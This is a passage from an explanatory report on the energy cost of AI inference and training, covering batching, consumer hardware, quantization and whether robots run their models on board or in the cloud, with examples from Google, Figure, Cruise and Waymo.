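Household chores are harder to compare, because tidying a room produces no text whose tokens could be counted, and there is no automatic test for when the room is tidy. A robot's computer must process camera images throughout the job, and its motors use energy that no language-model benchmark includes. The figure of 100 watts for a person is an average over day and night, and someone lifting and carrying uses two or three times as much. A fair comparison would have to meter the robot's battery, its charger and any remote computer while the robot tidied the room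 to the same standard as the person.

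## What large shared data centres save and how small a machine can be

The main energy advantage of a large shared machine over a small private one is batching, which depends on many people wanting the same model at the same moment. Batching probably explains most of the 32-fold gap in energy use between the mathematics problems that Luo and colleagues ran one at a time and their busy chat server.

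### How batching works

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. An accelerator can hold only a small part of the model beside its arithmetic circuits, so during a pass it fetches the parameters from memory piece by piece, uses each piece and overwrites it with the next. It has to fetch them all again for the next token. With one user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it fetches.

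With 64 users, the chip applies each piece of the model's parameters to one token from every user's text before it fetches the next piece, so reading the parameters once produces 64 tokens. When one answer is complete, a waiting request takes its place. The chip still has to do separate arithmetic for every token and read the intermediate results it stored for each user's earlier text (the key-value cache).

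For a batch of B requests, the energy per token is therefore roughly

E(B) = (R + P × t) / B + A + M

R is the energy for reading all the parameters once, P is the power the chip draws even when idle, and t is the time one pass takes. A batch of B tokens shares the energy R + Pt, so each token accounts for 1/B of it. A is the arithmetic energy for one token and M is the energy for reading one user's stored text, and sharing reduces neither. The time t rises with B, slowly at first and then in proportion once the arithmetic circuits are fully busy. Beyond that point, a bigger batch no longer reduces the idle energy per token.

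*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured how batching requests affects the energy use of a single H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, running Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The chip used 12.85 joules per token with one request, 0.88 with 16 and 0.30 with 64. If we assume that each pass uses a fixed amount of energy shared by the whole batch, plus a separate amount for each token, the first and last measurements give 12.75 joules per pass and 0.10 joules per token. These values predict 0.90 joules per token for a batch of 16, close to the measured 0.88.

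The 12.75 joules is also physically plausible. At 16 bits each, 32 billion parameters take up 512 billion bits. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, or 20 picojoules per bit, so reading the whole model should take about 10 joules. The chip also draws 69 watts when idle, which probably explains part of the difference. The close match may be partly luck, because the energy per bit varies between types of memory.

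In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the newer B200 chip with larger batches. They used conversations instead of Verma's test questions, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Batch size | Formula, joules per token | Measured on an H100 | Measured on a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.85 | 12.85 | – |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
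| 64 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |
| 128 | 0.20 | – | 0.21 |
| 512 | 0.13 | – | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0.10 | – | – |

Increasing the batch from 1 request to 64 saves 98 percent of the energy per request, but increasing it from 128 to 512 saved only 28 percent on the B200. In the formula, the energy that requests share equals the energy they use separately at a batch of about 127, so increasing the batch further could save at most half of the energy each request still uses.

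In other tests, the saving levelled off at different batch sizes. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain in generating text flattened at a batch of only 4. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found the steepest drop between 32 and 256, although a 70-billion-parameter model saved only about 25 percent over that range, much less than the formula above would give. The tests used different text lengths, chips and software, so there is no single batch size at which the saving ends.

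Memory often limits how many long texts a chip can process at once. Chung and colleagues could fit 512 ordinary conversations on one B200, but only 128 requests that involved long reasoning about hard science questions, because the stored text of each request takes up memory. At the same batch of 128, the long answers used 1.5 times as much energy per token as the short ones. At each task's largest batch, the ratio was 2.1, and because the long answers also had 11 times as many tokens, each used 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a short one.

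Extra memory can therefore save energy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters, left room for only 64 requests at once on one H100. Two H100s had room for 2,048 and used 68 percent less energy per token. The model already had plenty of room on one B200, which has more than twice the memory of an H100, so a second B200 only added overhead. The much larger DeepSeek R1 filled the memory of eight B200s while its energy per token was still falling as requests were added. So for the biggest models, a whole rack can be more efficient than a few chips.

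Batching saves little energy when a request has a long prompt and a short answer. The chip processes thousands of prompt tokens in parallel, so each time it reads the parameters it uses them for many tokens, even with a single request. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads on GPU Platforms* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of 1 and 16 for answers of ten tokens. The larger batch used 6.31 times less energy per token with 512 tokens of context, but only 1.17 times less with about 4,000.

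Batching also helps less with a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, because users in the same batch often need different parts of the model. In Verma's tests, increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 gave a 32-fold saving for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and a 43-fold saving for the ordinary Qwen3-32B.

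Larger batches generate tokens more slowly for each user. At a batch of 64, Verma's chip drew 446 watts and generated about 1,500 tokens a second, or 23 for each user. That is faster than most people read, but an agent that has to generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning would need about seven minutes. An operator who promises quick answers has to run smaller batches, which use more energy per token.

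### Microsoft's estimate for a chatbot query

In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a team at Microsoft calculated how much energy a query uses on well-used servers. They multiplied a server's power by the time it needs for an answer, then added the building's overhead. For example, a server with eight H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts in normal use. In one benchmark, such a server generates nearly 3,000 tokens a second running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters. That is 2.4 joules per token, or 0.2 watt-hours for a 300-token answer before cooling. The team repeated the calculation 10,000 times for three models with more than 200 billion parameters, varying the answer length, power and overhead. The median was 0.31 watt-hours per query, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60.

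Several widely cited figures are 4 to 20 times too high by this standard, because they are based on servers that answer one request at a time or lack the usual software that speeds up inference. The AI Energy Score, a public ranking, implies 1.01 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B after an adjustment for number format. The Microsoft team estimates 0.09, and two sets of measurements on servers that process requests in batches give 0.04 and 0.05. The International Energy Agency's figure for another open model, Mixtral 8x22B, is 1.25 watt-hours, about 20 times Microsoft's estimate for that model.

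The high figures are wrong for a popular chatbot, but they may be about right for someone who runs a large model alone. A company that keeps its own server for secrecy and runs one job at a time uses the full energy of reading the parameters for every token.

Longer answers take much more energy. When the median answer is 5,000 tokens instead of 300, the estimate rises from 0.31 to 3.91 watt-hours per query, about 13 times as much. The version published in the journal *Joule* attributes this to the extra tokens and to smaller batches. The true ratio may be higher, because the calculation assumes that a server's speed stays constant for very long answers, when in practice it falls. The calculation counts one prompt and one answer as a query, so an agent that calls the model a hundred times makes a hundred queries.

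Serving a billion ordinary queries a day would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or a steady 30 megawatts. If one query in ten were long, the total would more than double, to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The team expects better models, software and chips to cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Its members work for a company that sells these services, but Google's reported 33-fold cut in a single year makes the forecast look attainable.

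### Cooling and uneven demand

The Microsoft study assumes that cooling and power conversion add between 5 and 40 percent to the electricity that the computers use. Large, modern sites are near the bottom of that range. The best building therefore uses at most a quarter less electricity than the worst, which is useful but much smaller than the 43-fold saving from batching.

Pooling users with different habits saves more than good cooling does. Suppose each user needs the model 5 percent of the time, at random moments. Among 100 users, an average of 5 are active at once, but an operator who wants to serve everyone nearly all the time needs capacity for 11 or 12, more than twice the average. Among 10,000 users the average is 500, and capacity for 565 gives the same reliability with a margin of only 13 percent. The margin shrinks because the average grows in proportion to the number of users,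 while the fluctuations grow only with its square root.

Most users sleep at the same time, so their demand rises and falls together. The Microsoft team assumes that demand swings between 50 and 100 percent of capacity over a day. A server that draws 11.3 kilowatts at full load and 2.7 when idle then uses 8 percent more energy per task than one that is always full. Spare machines and the network each add another 10 percent, which compounds to 31 percent altogether. If a single firm ran the same server at full load for two hours a day and left it idling the rest of the time, each task would take 3.6 times as much energy as on a server that is always full. A global service can waste even less energy by filling the quiet hours in one region with work from another.

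### One training run for many copies

A model is trained once, so the energy used in training is the same however many copies run afterwards. A month-long training run in a 100-megawatt data centre would use 72 million kilowatt-hours. This figure is calculated from the size of the site rather than measured, because developers rarely publish the energy use of their largest runs.

Suppose the model then answers a billion queries a day for a year before a better one replaces it. Each query's share of the training energy is 0.2 watt-hours, which adds about 27 percent to the 0.73 watt-hours that the Microsoft figures imply for an average query with all overheads. If the model had far fewer users and answered only a million queries a day, the training would come to nearly 200 watt-hours per query, far more than all the other energy each query uses.

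Altman's comparison with raising a person can also be made per hour of work. A human body uses 17,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years of growing up. Spread over a 40-year career at 1,760 hours a year, that is 250 watt-hours for each hour worked. Training the model would use the same energy per hour of work if about 33,000 copies ran around the clock for a year, each doing as much work in an hour as a person does. The figure would be 8 watt-hours with a million copies and more than 8,000 with a thousand.

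Developers also use energy on experiments and failed attempts. If these used ten times as much energy as the final run, the break-even point would be about 360,000 copies, which is still a small number for a system that could do common office work. Each additional human accountant, by contrast, requires another full upbringing, although people would raise children even if machines did all the accounting.

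The saving depends on the copies being the same. If every customer needed a model with all its parameters retrained, customers could not share the training energy, and the data centre could not read one set of parameters to serve a batch of requests from different customers.

### What runs on a laptop or a phone

A personal machine has to hold the model in its own memory. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, makes this easier. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 57 gibibytes, and the usual four-bit version is about 30 percent of that size. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that the memory available to consumer accelerators grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. Machines that had 10 to 20 gigabytes in 2020 have successors with 128 to 512.

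The study tested more than 20 models small enough for such machines on about a million real chat prompts and reasoning questions. An answer to a chat prompt counted as a success if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The best small model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2 percent of the prompts and questions. The best of 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, which fits on an Apple Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, succeeded on 71.3 percent.

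The study's figure of 88.7 percent assumes that someone picks the best small model for each question after seeing all the answers. Even with that assumption, the figure drops to about 60 percent in technical fields such as engineering. The study also tested single questions, while most paid work consists of longer tasks.

Longer tasks have now been within reach of small machines for a while, but with many failures:

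| Machine and model | Memory | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B at four bits | 8 GB | 9.5 W | 38 percent of questions right, 37 seconds each |
| M1 Max laptop, Qwen3-Coder-30B at four bits | 24 GB needed | peaks above 40 W | 18.8 percent of software bugs fixed, 8 minutes per attempt |
| M4 Max desktop, MiniMax-M2.5, compressed | 128 GB | 295 W | 37.5 percent of command-line tasks completed |

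The phone and desktop results come from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, and the laptop results from *AgentStop*. A full 100-watt-hour laptop battery would last for about 37 attempts, of which seven would succeed. Failed attempts took twice as much energy as successful ones. The chip got close to 95 °C, which suggests heat would limit a thin device before the battery did.

The phone used about 0.1 watt-hours per question, a third of Microsoft's median for a query in a data centre. But its model has only 4 billion parameters, and the 37-second wait would annoy most people. The wait is long because the iPhone reads its memory at only 60 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8,000 for the B200.

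Phones have improved since that test. *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model released in 2026, runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of two years earlier. Tunguz compares them on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and calculates that the number of parameters needed for GPT-4o's score fell 450-fold in 23 months. That implies GPT-4o had 1.8 trillion parameters, if the phone model has about 4 billion, as its name suggests. OpenAI has not published the number, and an estimate cited in the Microsoft study assumes 200 billion, which would make the reduction 50-fold. Either reduction is large, but one short test is weak evidence of how the two models compare on other work.

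Desktop computers can run models closer to the frontier than phones can. According to an Epoch AI analysis reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The results for agents also suggest that a desktop that matches last year's frontier on exam questions may be further behind on a task that takes a hundred steps.

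### How much less efficient personal machines are

Data-centre chips have only a modest lead in energy efficiency when they handle one request at a time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran identical models on an M4 Max and a B200, and measured efficiency as the share of correct answers divided by the energy used. The B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as efficient as the M4 Max. A more specialised chip, the SambaNova SN40L, was 6.5 to 7.4 times as efficient as the M4 Max.

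A B200 in a data centre would rarely serve one request at a time, though. When it processed requests in batches of 64, its energy per query for an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. A Mac that serves only its owner can't share energy across users in this way. The chip and batching together make the busy B200 about 28 times as efficient as the Mac for this model, and 31 times for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the gap comes from batching rather than the chip.

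The Mac's power readings look too high, which would exaggerate the efficiency gap between it and the B200. Dividing the Mac's accuracy by its accuracy per watt gives about 350 watts for a model with 4 billion parameters. Yet *AgentStop* recorded peaks of a little over 40 watts on an older Mac running a bigger model. If the true figure were a quarter of the reading, the busy B200 would be seven or eight times as efficient as the Mac.

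The comparison was similar on agent tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 used 6.6 kilojoules per command-line task on the Mac and 2.3 on a server with eight H100s. The Mac took 11 times as long, and the model was slightly less accurate on it, at 37.5 percent compared with 39.7.

A personal machine can still save energy if it runs a much smaller model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries in which software sends easy queries to small models on Macs and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With 80 percent of queries routed correctly, energy use was 64 percent lower than when Qwen3-235B answered everything. They attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models rather than to the Macs. A data centre could run the same small models in batches and would probably save even more.

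A 30-fold disadvantage matters less for the spread of AI than it seems. Running a desktop at 300 watts for an hour costs under four cents at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which its owner would hardly notice. The disadvantage matters much more for a company that wants a million copies, or for a machine that carries its own battery.

### When compression costs energy

Running a four-bit model requires reading fewer bits for each token than running a 16-bit one. In Verma's tests, a four-bit version of Qwen3-32B used 36 percent less energy per token than the 16-bit version when handling a single request and 24 percent less in a batch of 64. But Chung and colleagues found that eight-bit models used 13 to 56 percent more energy than 16-bit ones in batches of 8 to 16, because converting between number formats takes extra work. In batches above 64, the eight-bit models nearly always used less.

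Compression also makes a model slightly worse, and an agent may need extra steps to make up for it. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, gave two models 29 tasks with automatic checks, from database queries to repairs of a software library. The four-bit versions used 6 to 16 percent less energy per token than the eight-bit versions on average. For each completed task, the ratio between the two versions is

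energy per token × tokens per completed task × allowance for tools and waiting.

In one task, the agent summarised a company's sales by type of customer. Both versions succeeded all ten times. The four-bit version used 14 percent less energy per token but 59 percent more tokens, and slightly less of its energy went on tools and waiting. Overall, it used 29 percent more energy for the same job (0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29). In the worst case, the four-bit version used 3.5 times as much. The extra tokens came from badly formed commands, repeats of tests that had already passed, and wrong answers that wasted a whole attempt.

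Such reversals were uncommon. In each of three rounds of testing, both versions completed between 21 and 26 tasks often enough to compare, and only three of those tasks showed a reversal that chance could not easily explain. The original 16-bit model never clearly used less energy than the compressed ones. Someone choosing a model for a small machine should still start with a compressed one, but should measure the energy it uses per finished task instead of relying on the figure per token.

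### Would human-level AI stay in a few conspicuous places?

Some people find the size of today's machines reassuring. If human-level AI needed the power and floor space of a supercomputer for its first few decades, it would stay in a small number of large sites whose locations everyone could see. This argument holds only if one copy fills a whole site and continues to do so for decades.

One copy of a large AI model already needs only a small part of a data centre. At four bits per parameter, NVIDIA's 10-trillion-parameter model fits in 18 Rubin accelerators, a quarter of a rack. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the accelerators draw 45 kilowatts, less than a four-hundredth of what the supercomputer Frontier draws. They can serve many users at once. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their best models, so a leading one could need more. Even if it needed a few racks, someone looking at an ordinary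 data centre from the street could not tell whether they ran an AI model or a payroll system.

The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks quickly, although nobody measures it directly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks. Prices also drop when sellers compete harder, so the hardware requirement has probably fallen more slowly than prices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy per watt on personal machines rose 5.3-fold in two years, or about 2.3-fold a year. This measure is cruder because it combines better answers with lower power use.

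Going from 45 kilowatts to a 100-watt laptop would take a 450-fold reduction. That would take a little over seven years at 2.3-fold a year, and about four at fivefold a year. Even starting from Frontier's 21 megawatts, the slower rate would reach 100 watts in 15 years. These are extrapolations, and the rate may well fall, because developers can't go from 16 bits to four a second time and a model with few parameters can store fewer facts. But for the claim about conspicuous sites to hold, progress would have to slow down drastically and soon.

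The claim works better for training, because a month at 100 megawatts is hard to hide. But this applies only to training models at the newest level of ability. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training computing each year. If the power needed falls at the same rate, a run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 17 next year, under 3 the year after and half a megawatt in the third year. A post on LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the reduction could be as much as 60-fold a year. One reply cautions that training is no longer a good guide to the total computing needed, because reasoning models do more of their computing when they run. And once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, nobody has to repeat the training.

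Large sites will probably remain necessary for training the most capable models and for running millions of copies. By monitoring these sites, inspectors could learn who can do either. They would miss a single copy of last year's best model running on a rack in a rented room, and within a few years such a copy might run on a machine that fits on a desk.

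## Where robots in use keep their computing

A computer that fits on a desk may still be too heavy for a robot, or drain its battery too quickly. Engineers can put a robot's computing inside its body (on-board computing), on a server nearby (edge computing) or in a distant data centre (cloud computing). Some writers argue that a human-like mind will not fit inside a robot's body for the foreseeable future, so robots will have to connect to one wirelessly.

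### Huang's million-fold gap

Bill Huang makes this argument most fully in *Robots with Their Heads in the Clouds*, a Scientific American essay from the 4G era. Huang writes that a silicon equivalent of the human brain would weigh a million times as much and use a million times as much power. Huang takes the brain to weigh 1.5 kilograms and use 40 watts, so the machine would weigh 1,500 tonnes and use 40 megawatts, as much power as 100,000 homes. Since no robot could carry it, Huang proposes keeping it in the cloud, where a million robots would share it over mobile networks.

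The factor of a million comes from a comparison of electric currents. Huang states that brain circuits carry picoamps and computer circuits microamps, and applies the formula P = I²R, where P is power, I is current and R is resistance. But Huang writes a picoamp as 10⁻⁹ amps, which is a nanoamp; a picoamp is 10⁻¹² amps. Nanoamps and microamps differ by a factor of a thousand, so their squares differ by a factor of a million, as in the essay. With picoamps, the squares would differ by a factor of a trillion, and the silicon brain would draw 40 terawatts, more than all of humanity uses.

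The formula also gives the right ratio only if both circuits have the same resistance, and they don't. Power also equals current times voltage, which is easier to check. Signals are about 0.1 volts in the brain and a little under 1 volt in a chip. A nanoamp at 0.1 volts is 10⁻¹⁰ watts and a microamp at 1 volt is 10⁻⁶ watts, so the transistor draws ten thousand times as much power as the neuron, not a million times. The energy used also depends on how long the current flows. If the neuron's current lasts a millisecond and the transistor's lasts a nanosecond, the neuron uses 10⁻¹³ joules and the transistor uses 10⁻¹⁵, a hundred times less. But a computer needs many transistors to do the work of one synapse, so we can't tell which machine is more efficient by comparing single currents.

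Huang's figure of 40 megawatts could still be right by luck. Carlsmith thought 10²¹ FLOP/s was very likely to be enough to match a brain, and current chips would need a similar amount of power, 50 megawatts, to reach that speed.

Even if the figure of 40 megawatts is right, energy would not make such minds rare, because a million robots sharing the machine would use 40 watts each, the amount Huang allows for a human brain. Huang thinks the robots could share it because it might run a million times faster than a brain. If so, an engineer could try to build a slower, smaller machine for a single robot. Memory would then be the obstacle, since 10¹⁴ connection strengths fill the fast memory of 174 current accelerators, however slowly the machine runs.

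A robot can leave some decisions, such as which cup to pick up next, to a distant computer, but fast corrections to its movement need a closer one. Some robots correct their balance a thousand times a second. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a computer more than 100 kilometres away couldn't answer in time even if processing took no time. Huang compares networks to nerves, writing that a signal takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to get from the brain to the muscles and organs, while a 4G network can carry data thousands of kilometres in under 100. The comparison is partly right, but it omits the remote computer's processing time and the many reflexes that the spinal cord handles without waiting for the brain.

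Huang had a commercial interest in the conclusion because he founded CloudMinds, a cloud robotics startup, and had been president of the China Mobile Research Institute. The errors in the physics matter more because anyone can check them.

In *The Miracle and Menace of AI Part 3*, the chemist Brandon Aldinger (2025) argues that AI programs can't run on a phone, a self-driving car or "any kind of robot", and that AI-powered devices would freeze if their data centre went offline. This is a fair description of the largest models. The 10-trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's comparisons needs accelerators that draw about 45 kilowatts, which would empty a humanoid robot's battery in about three minutes. But phones already run models with 4 billion parameters, and some robots run larger ones on board.

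### From remote-brained robots to cloud robotics

Roboticists were controlling robots from remote computers long before 4G. In the 1990s, Masayuki Inaba's group at the University of Tokyo built robots whose computers stayed in the laboratory. Inaba, Kagami and Inoue (1997), in *Real-time vision plus remote-brained design opens a new world for experimental robotics*, call this place the "mother environment". The body communicated with it by radio, and researchers could carry the software over from one generation of robots to the next. *Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach* describes one of the bodies, with two arms and two legs.

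Inaba's group kept its robots' computers outside their bodies because it wanted robots that were both agile and clever. In *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach*, Inaba, Kagami and colleagues (2000) expected common sense to require massively parallel computers, and wrote that it was hard to build limber robots that "have to carry along heavy brains". Keeping the computers outside let the group test AI methods on a real body, whereas earlier researchers could only simulate one. Inaba (1997), in *Remote-Brained Robots*, also valued the freedom to use large parallel machines.

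This was a practical choice given the computers of the time, and it did not depend on any claim about later ones. The group also recognised that a robot must make some movements before slow reasoning can finish. *Design and implementation of brain real-time part for remote-brained robot approach* describes a separate real-time layer of the remote brain, used for a humanoid's reactive movements.

James Kuffner worked in the same Tokyo laboratory from 1999 to 2001 and later joined Google. According to the Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*, he coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. His talk that year, *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010), pointed to the Tokyo robots as a forerunner and argued that moving heavy computing to a data centre would make robots cheaper and lighter, with longer battery life. The data centre's owner could also upgrade the processors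 without touching the robots. Mobile broadband had become about 2,400 times faster in ten years, from 64 kilobits a second to 150 megabits, which made the idea far more practical than in Inaba's day.

Kuffner also wanted robots to share what they learned, and Huang's argument about weight has little bearing on that. If one robot learns how to grasp a jug, all the others can download the answer. Kuffner's example of a hard problem to solve in the cloud was "God's number", the most moves that any position of a Rubik's cube needs. The calculation covered 43 quintillion positions and took 35 years of processor time, but no robot would have to repeat it. Sharing doesn't require a permanent connection, because a robot could download new skills overnight and work offline all day.

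Kuffner, who coined the term "cloud robotics", was asked at a 2016 conference what would happen if the network went down. He answered that all safety-critical functions, such as a walking robot's balance, must be able to run locally (Demaitre, 2016, *Cloud Robotics Will Lead to General-Purpose Robots, Says Toyota's Kuffner*).

### Google's remote and on-board models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google has published some versions that run on remote computers and others that run on the robot.

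*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a system from March 2025 that splits the model in two. A large network in the cloud, the backbone, interprets the images and the instruction, and a smaller one on the robot, the decoder, turns the result into movements. Google trained the backbone to imitate its larger Gemini Robotics-ER model and cut the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The total latency, from an observation to the arrival of the action computed from it, is about 250 milliseconds.

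If the robot had to wait 250 milliseconds for each movement, it could make only four a second. Instead, the system sends a "chunk" of several movements at a time, and the robot carries out 50 movements a second. It completes 12 or 13 in 250 milliseconds, so a chunk at least that long can cover the wait for the next one. However, the last movements in a chunk are based on an old picture of the scene.

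Google compared this system with two smaller models running on a workstation beside the robot. All three learned from the same mixture of data. On 20 tasks, such as folding cloth and opening a glasses case, the cloud system succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on half, and it was the only one to complete some of the hardest tasks. This suggests that a large remote model can be worth the delay. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in design and earlier training. The workstation was also a poor stand-in for a robot's own computer, because its graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, is rated at 450 watts, about as much as an entire humanoid uses.

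Three months later, Google released a VLA model that runs entirely on the robot and keeps most of the cloud version's ability. Charts in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) show that, in tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the on-board model succeeded about 52 to 74 percent of the time, the cloud version 60 to 75, and the best earlier on-board model only 11 to 36. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) describes the two new models as performing similarly at generalisation and at following instructions. The same charts show a wider gap on newly learned tasks. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each task, the on-board model succeeded 68 percent of the time and the cloud version 80, so the on-board model failed 1.6 times as often.

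In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three models. The main VLA model can control a whole humanoid, including the legs and five-fingered hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2. ER 2, a planning model, breaks a job into steps and checks progress over several minutes. The third model, On-Device 2, runs on the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* (2026), an independent analysis, describes the main VLA model as running in the cloud and notes that Google has not disclosed its control rate.

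The on-board model does less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists weaknesses in unfamiliar tasks and in controlling robots with many joints. Google tested the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots and treats walking and whole-body control as out of scope. The model adapts quickly to new robot bodies, though. With up to two hours of demonstrations per task, its success rate on a two-armed Dexmate robot rose from 24.4 to 75.6 percent, while its predecessor reached 33.3 percent.

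The planner works much more slowly than the models that move the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* reports that the planner's streaming version accepts at most one image a second and produces text and commands for other software, never joint movements. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can give the planner a VLA model as a tool to call when the robot needs to move. Such a planner can run in a distant data centre because a delay of a few tenths of a second hardly affects a plan that lasts minutes.

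### Humanoids that carry their own models

Figure, an American maker of humanoids, took the other route. Figure's *Helix* describes a VLA model that runs entirely on two low-power graphics chips inside the robot. It has a large, slow network for understanding the scene and a small, fast one for moving the upper body. In 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extended control to the whole body and added a third network for balance:

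| Network | Parameters | Updates per second | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | 7 billion | 7 to 9 | Interprets images and instructions |
| System 1 | 80 million | 200 | Chooses joint movements |
| System 0 (Helix 02) | 10 million | 1,000 | Keeps balance and handles contact |

The sizes of the upper two networks are those of the original Helix. System 2 passes its interpretation to System 1 as a list of numbers, and System 1 makes 22 to 29 decisions before the next list arrives. During training, Figure gave System 2 slightly older images than System 1, to match the delay on the real robot.

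System 2 produces a new list every 110 to 140 milliseconds, not much sooner than Google's cloud backbone replies, so keeping a large model on board does not by itself make it fast. To compensate, both companies use a small network inside the robot for quick decisions. With that design, whether the large network runs in the robot or in the cloud matters less than one might expect, as long as the robot stays connected.

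A robot can easily carry a model with seven billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and reading it eight times a second requires 28 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about half of what an iPhone 16 Pro has. At 16 bits, both requirements would be four times as high. Figure does not publish the number format it uses or how much power its chips draw.

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the Figure 03 robot has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, enough for five hours at peak performance. The whole robot, including its motors, therefore uses an average of 460 watts, about twice what a person uses when lifting and carrying. Charging at 2 kilowatts takes at least 70 minutes, so a robot that alternated between work and charging could work about 80 percent of the time. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots, draws up to 130 watts.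 In a robot with the same total consumption, it could use up to 28 percent of the battery's energy.

Claims about which computing can't be done on board a robot go out of date quickly. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, states that VLA models such as π0 have to run on an A100 in the cloud because on-board hardware is too slow and has too little memory. In the survey's example, a robot runs ten control cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds and the usual software for passing images takes 6 to 18, which leaves 2 to 24 for the network. But *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0 at 19 runs a second on a Jetson Thor, an on-board computer, which is more than the ten the survey's example requires.

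Larger models may already be in use. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reported in December 2026 that Amazon has a 62-billion-parameter model "running on 500 robots". Each robot could carry the model, or servers could control all 500. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up 31 gigabytes and fit in a Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory, so its size alone doesn't show where it runs.

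The same site puts shipments of humanoids in 2026 at more than 38,000. If they all ran at once and each used as much power as a Figure 03, they would draw about 17 megawatts, less than the supercomputer Frontier. Much of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot can be useful without doing a skilled person's job.

### Robotaxis and lost connections

A late reply from a remote computer could cause a robotaxi to kill someone, so Waymo runs its driving software on a computer in the car. Google's early self-driving car, Waymo's predecessor, relied on the network for maps and street images, according to the Aspen Institute. When Waymo's software has low confidence about a situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a human helper over the mobile network. The helper answers or suggests a path, and the software stays in control.

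A car can also carry much more computing than a humanoid robot. The Jaguar I-Pace, for years the main car in Waymo's fleet, has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours, 39 times the capacity of the Figure 03 humanoid's. With both machines standing still, a one-kilowatt computer could run for almost four days on the car's battery but only 2.3 hours on the robot's.

A car that does its driving computation on board can still depend on a connection. In June 2022, nearly 60 robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, stopped in San Francisco over about 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages reported by Wired. The cars could still bring themselves to a halt without the server, but they didn't continue their journeys, and some blocked crosswalks and traffic. Aldinger's picture of machines freezing is therefore realistic, although these cars had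 enough computing on board to drive and stopped because their design required contact with a server.

Waymo had a different kind of failure in the same city on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a human helper to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

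In that case, the cars needed more human attention than was available. A small pool of helpers can serve many cars only if the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes them all need it at once. Robots that share a remote model would have the same problem if an emergency made them all use it at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions themselves.

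### Why builders choose one place or the other

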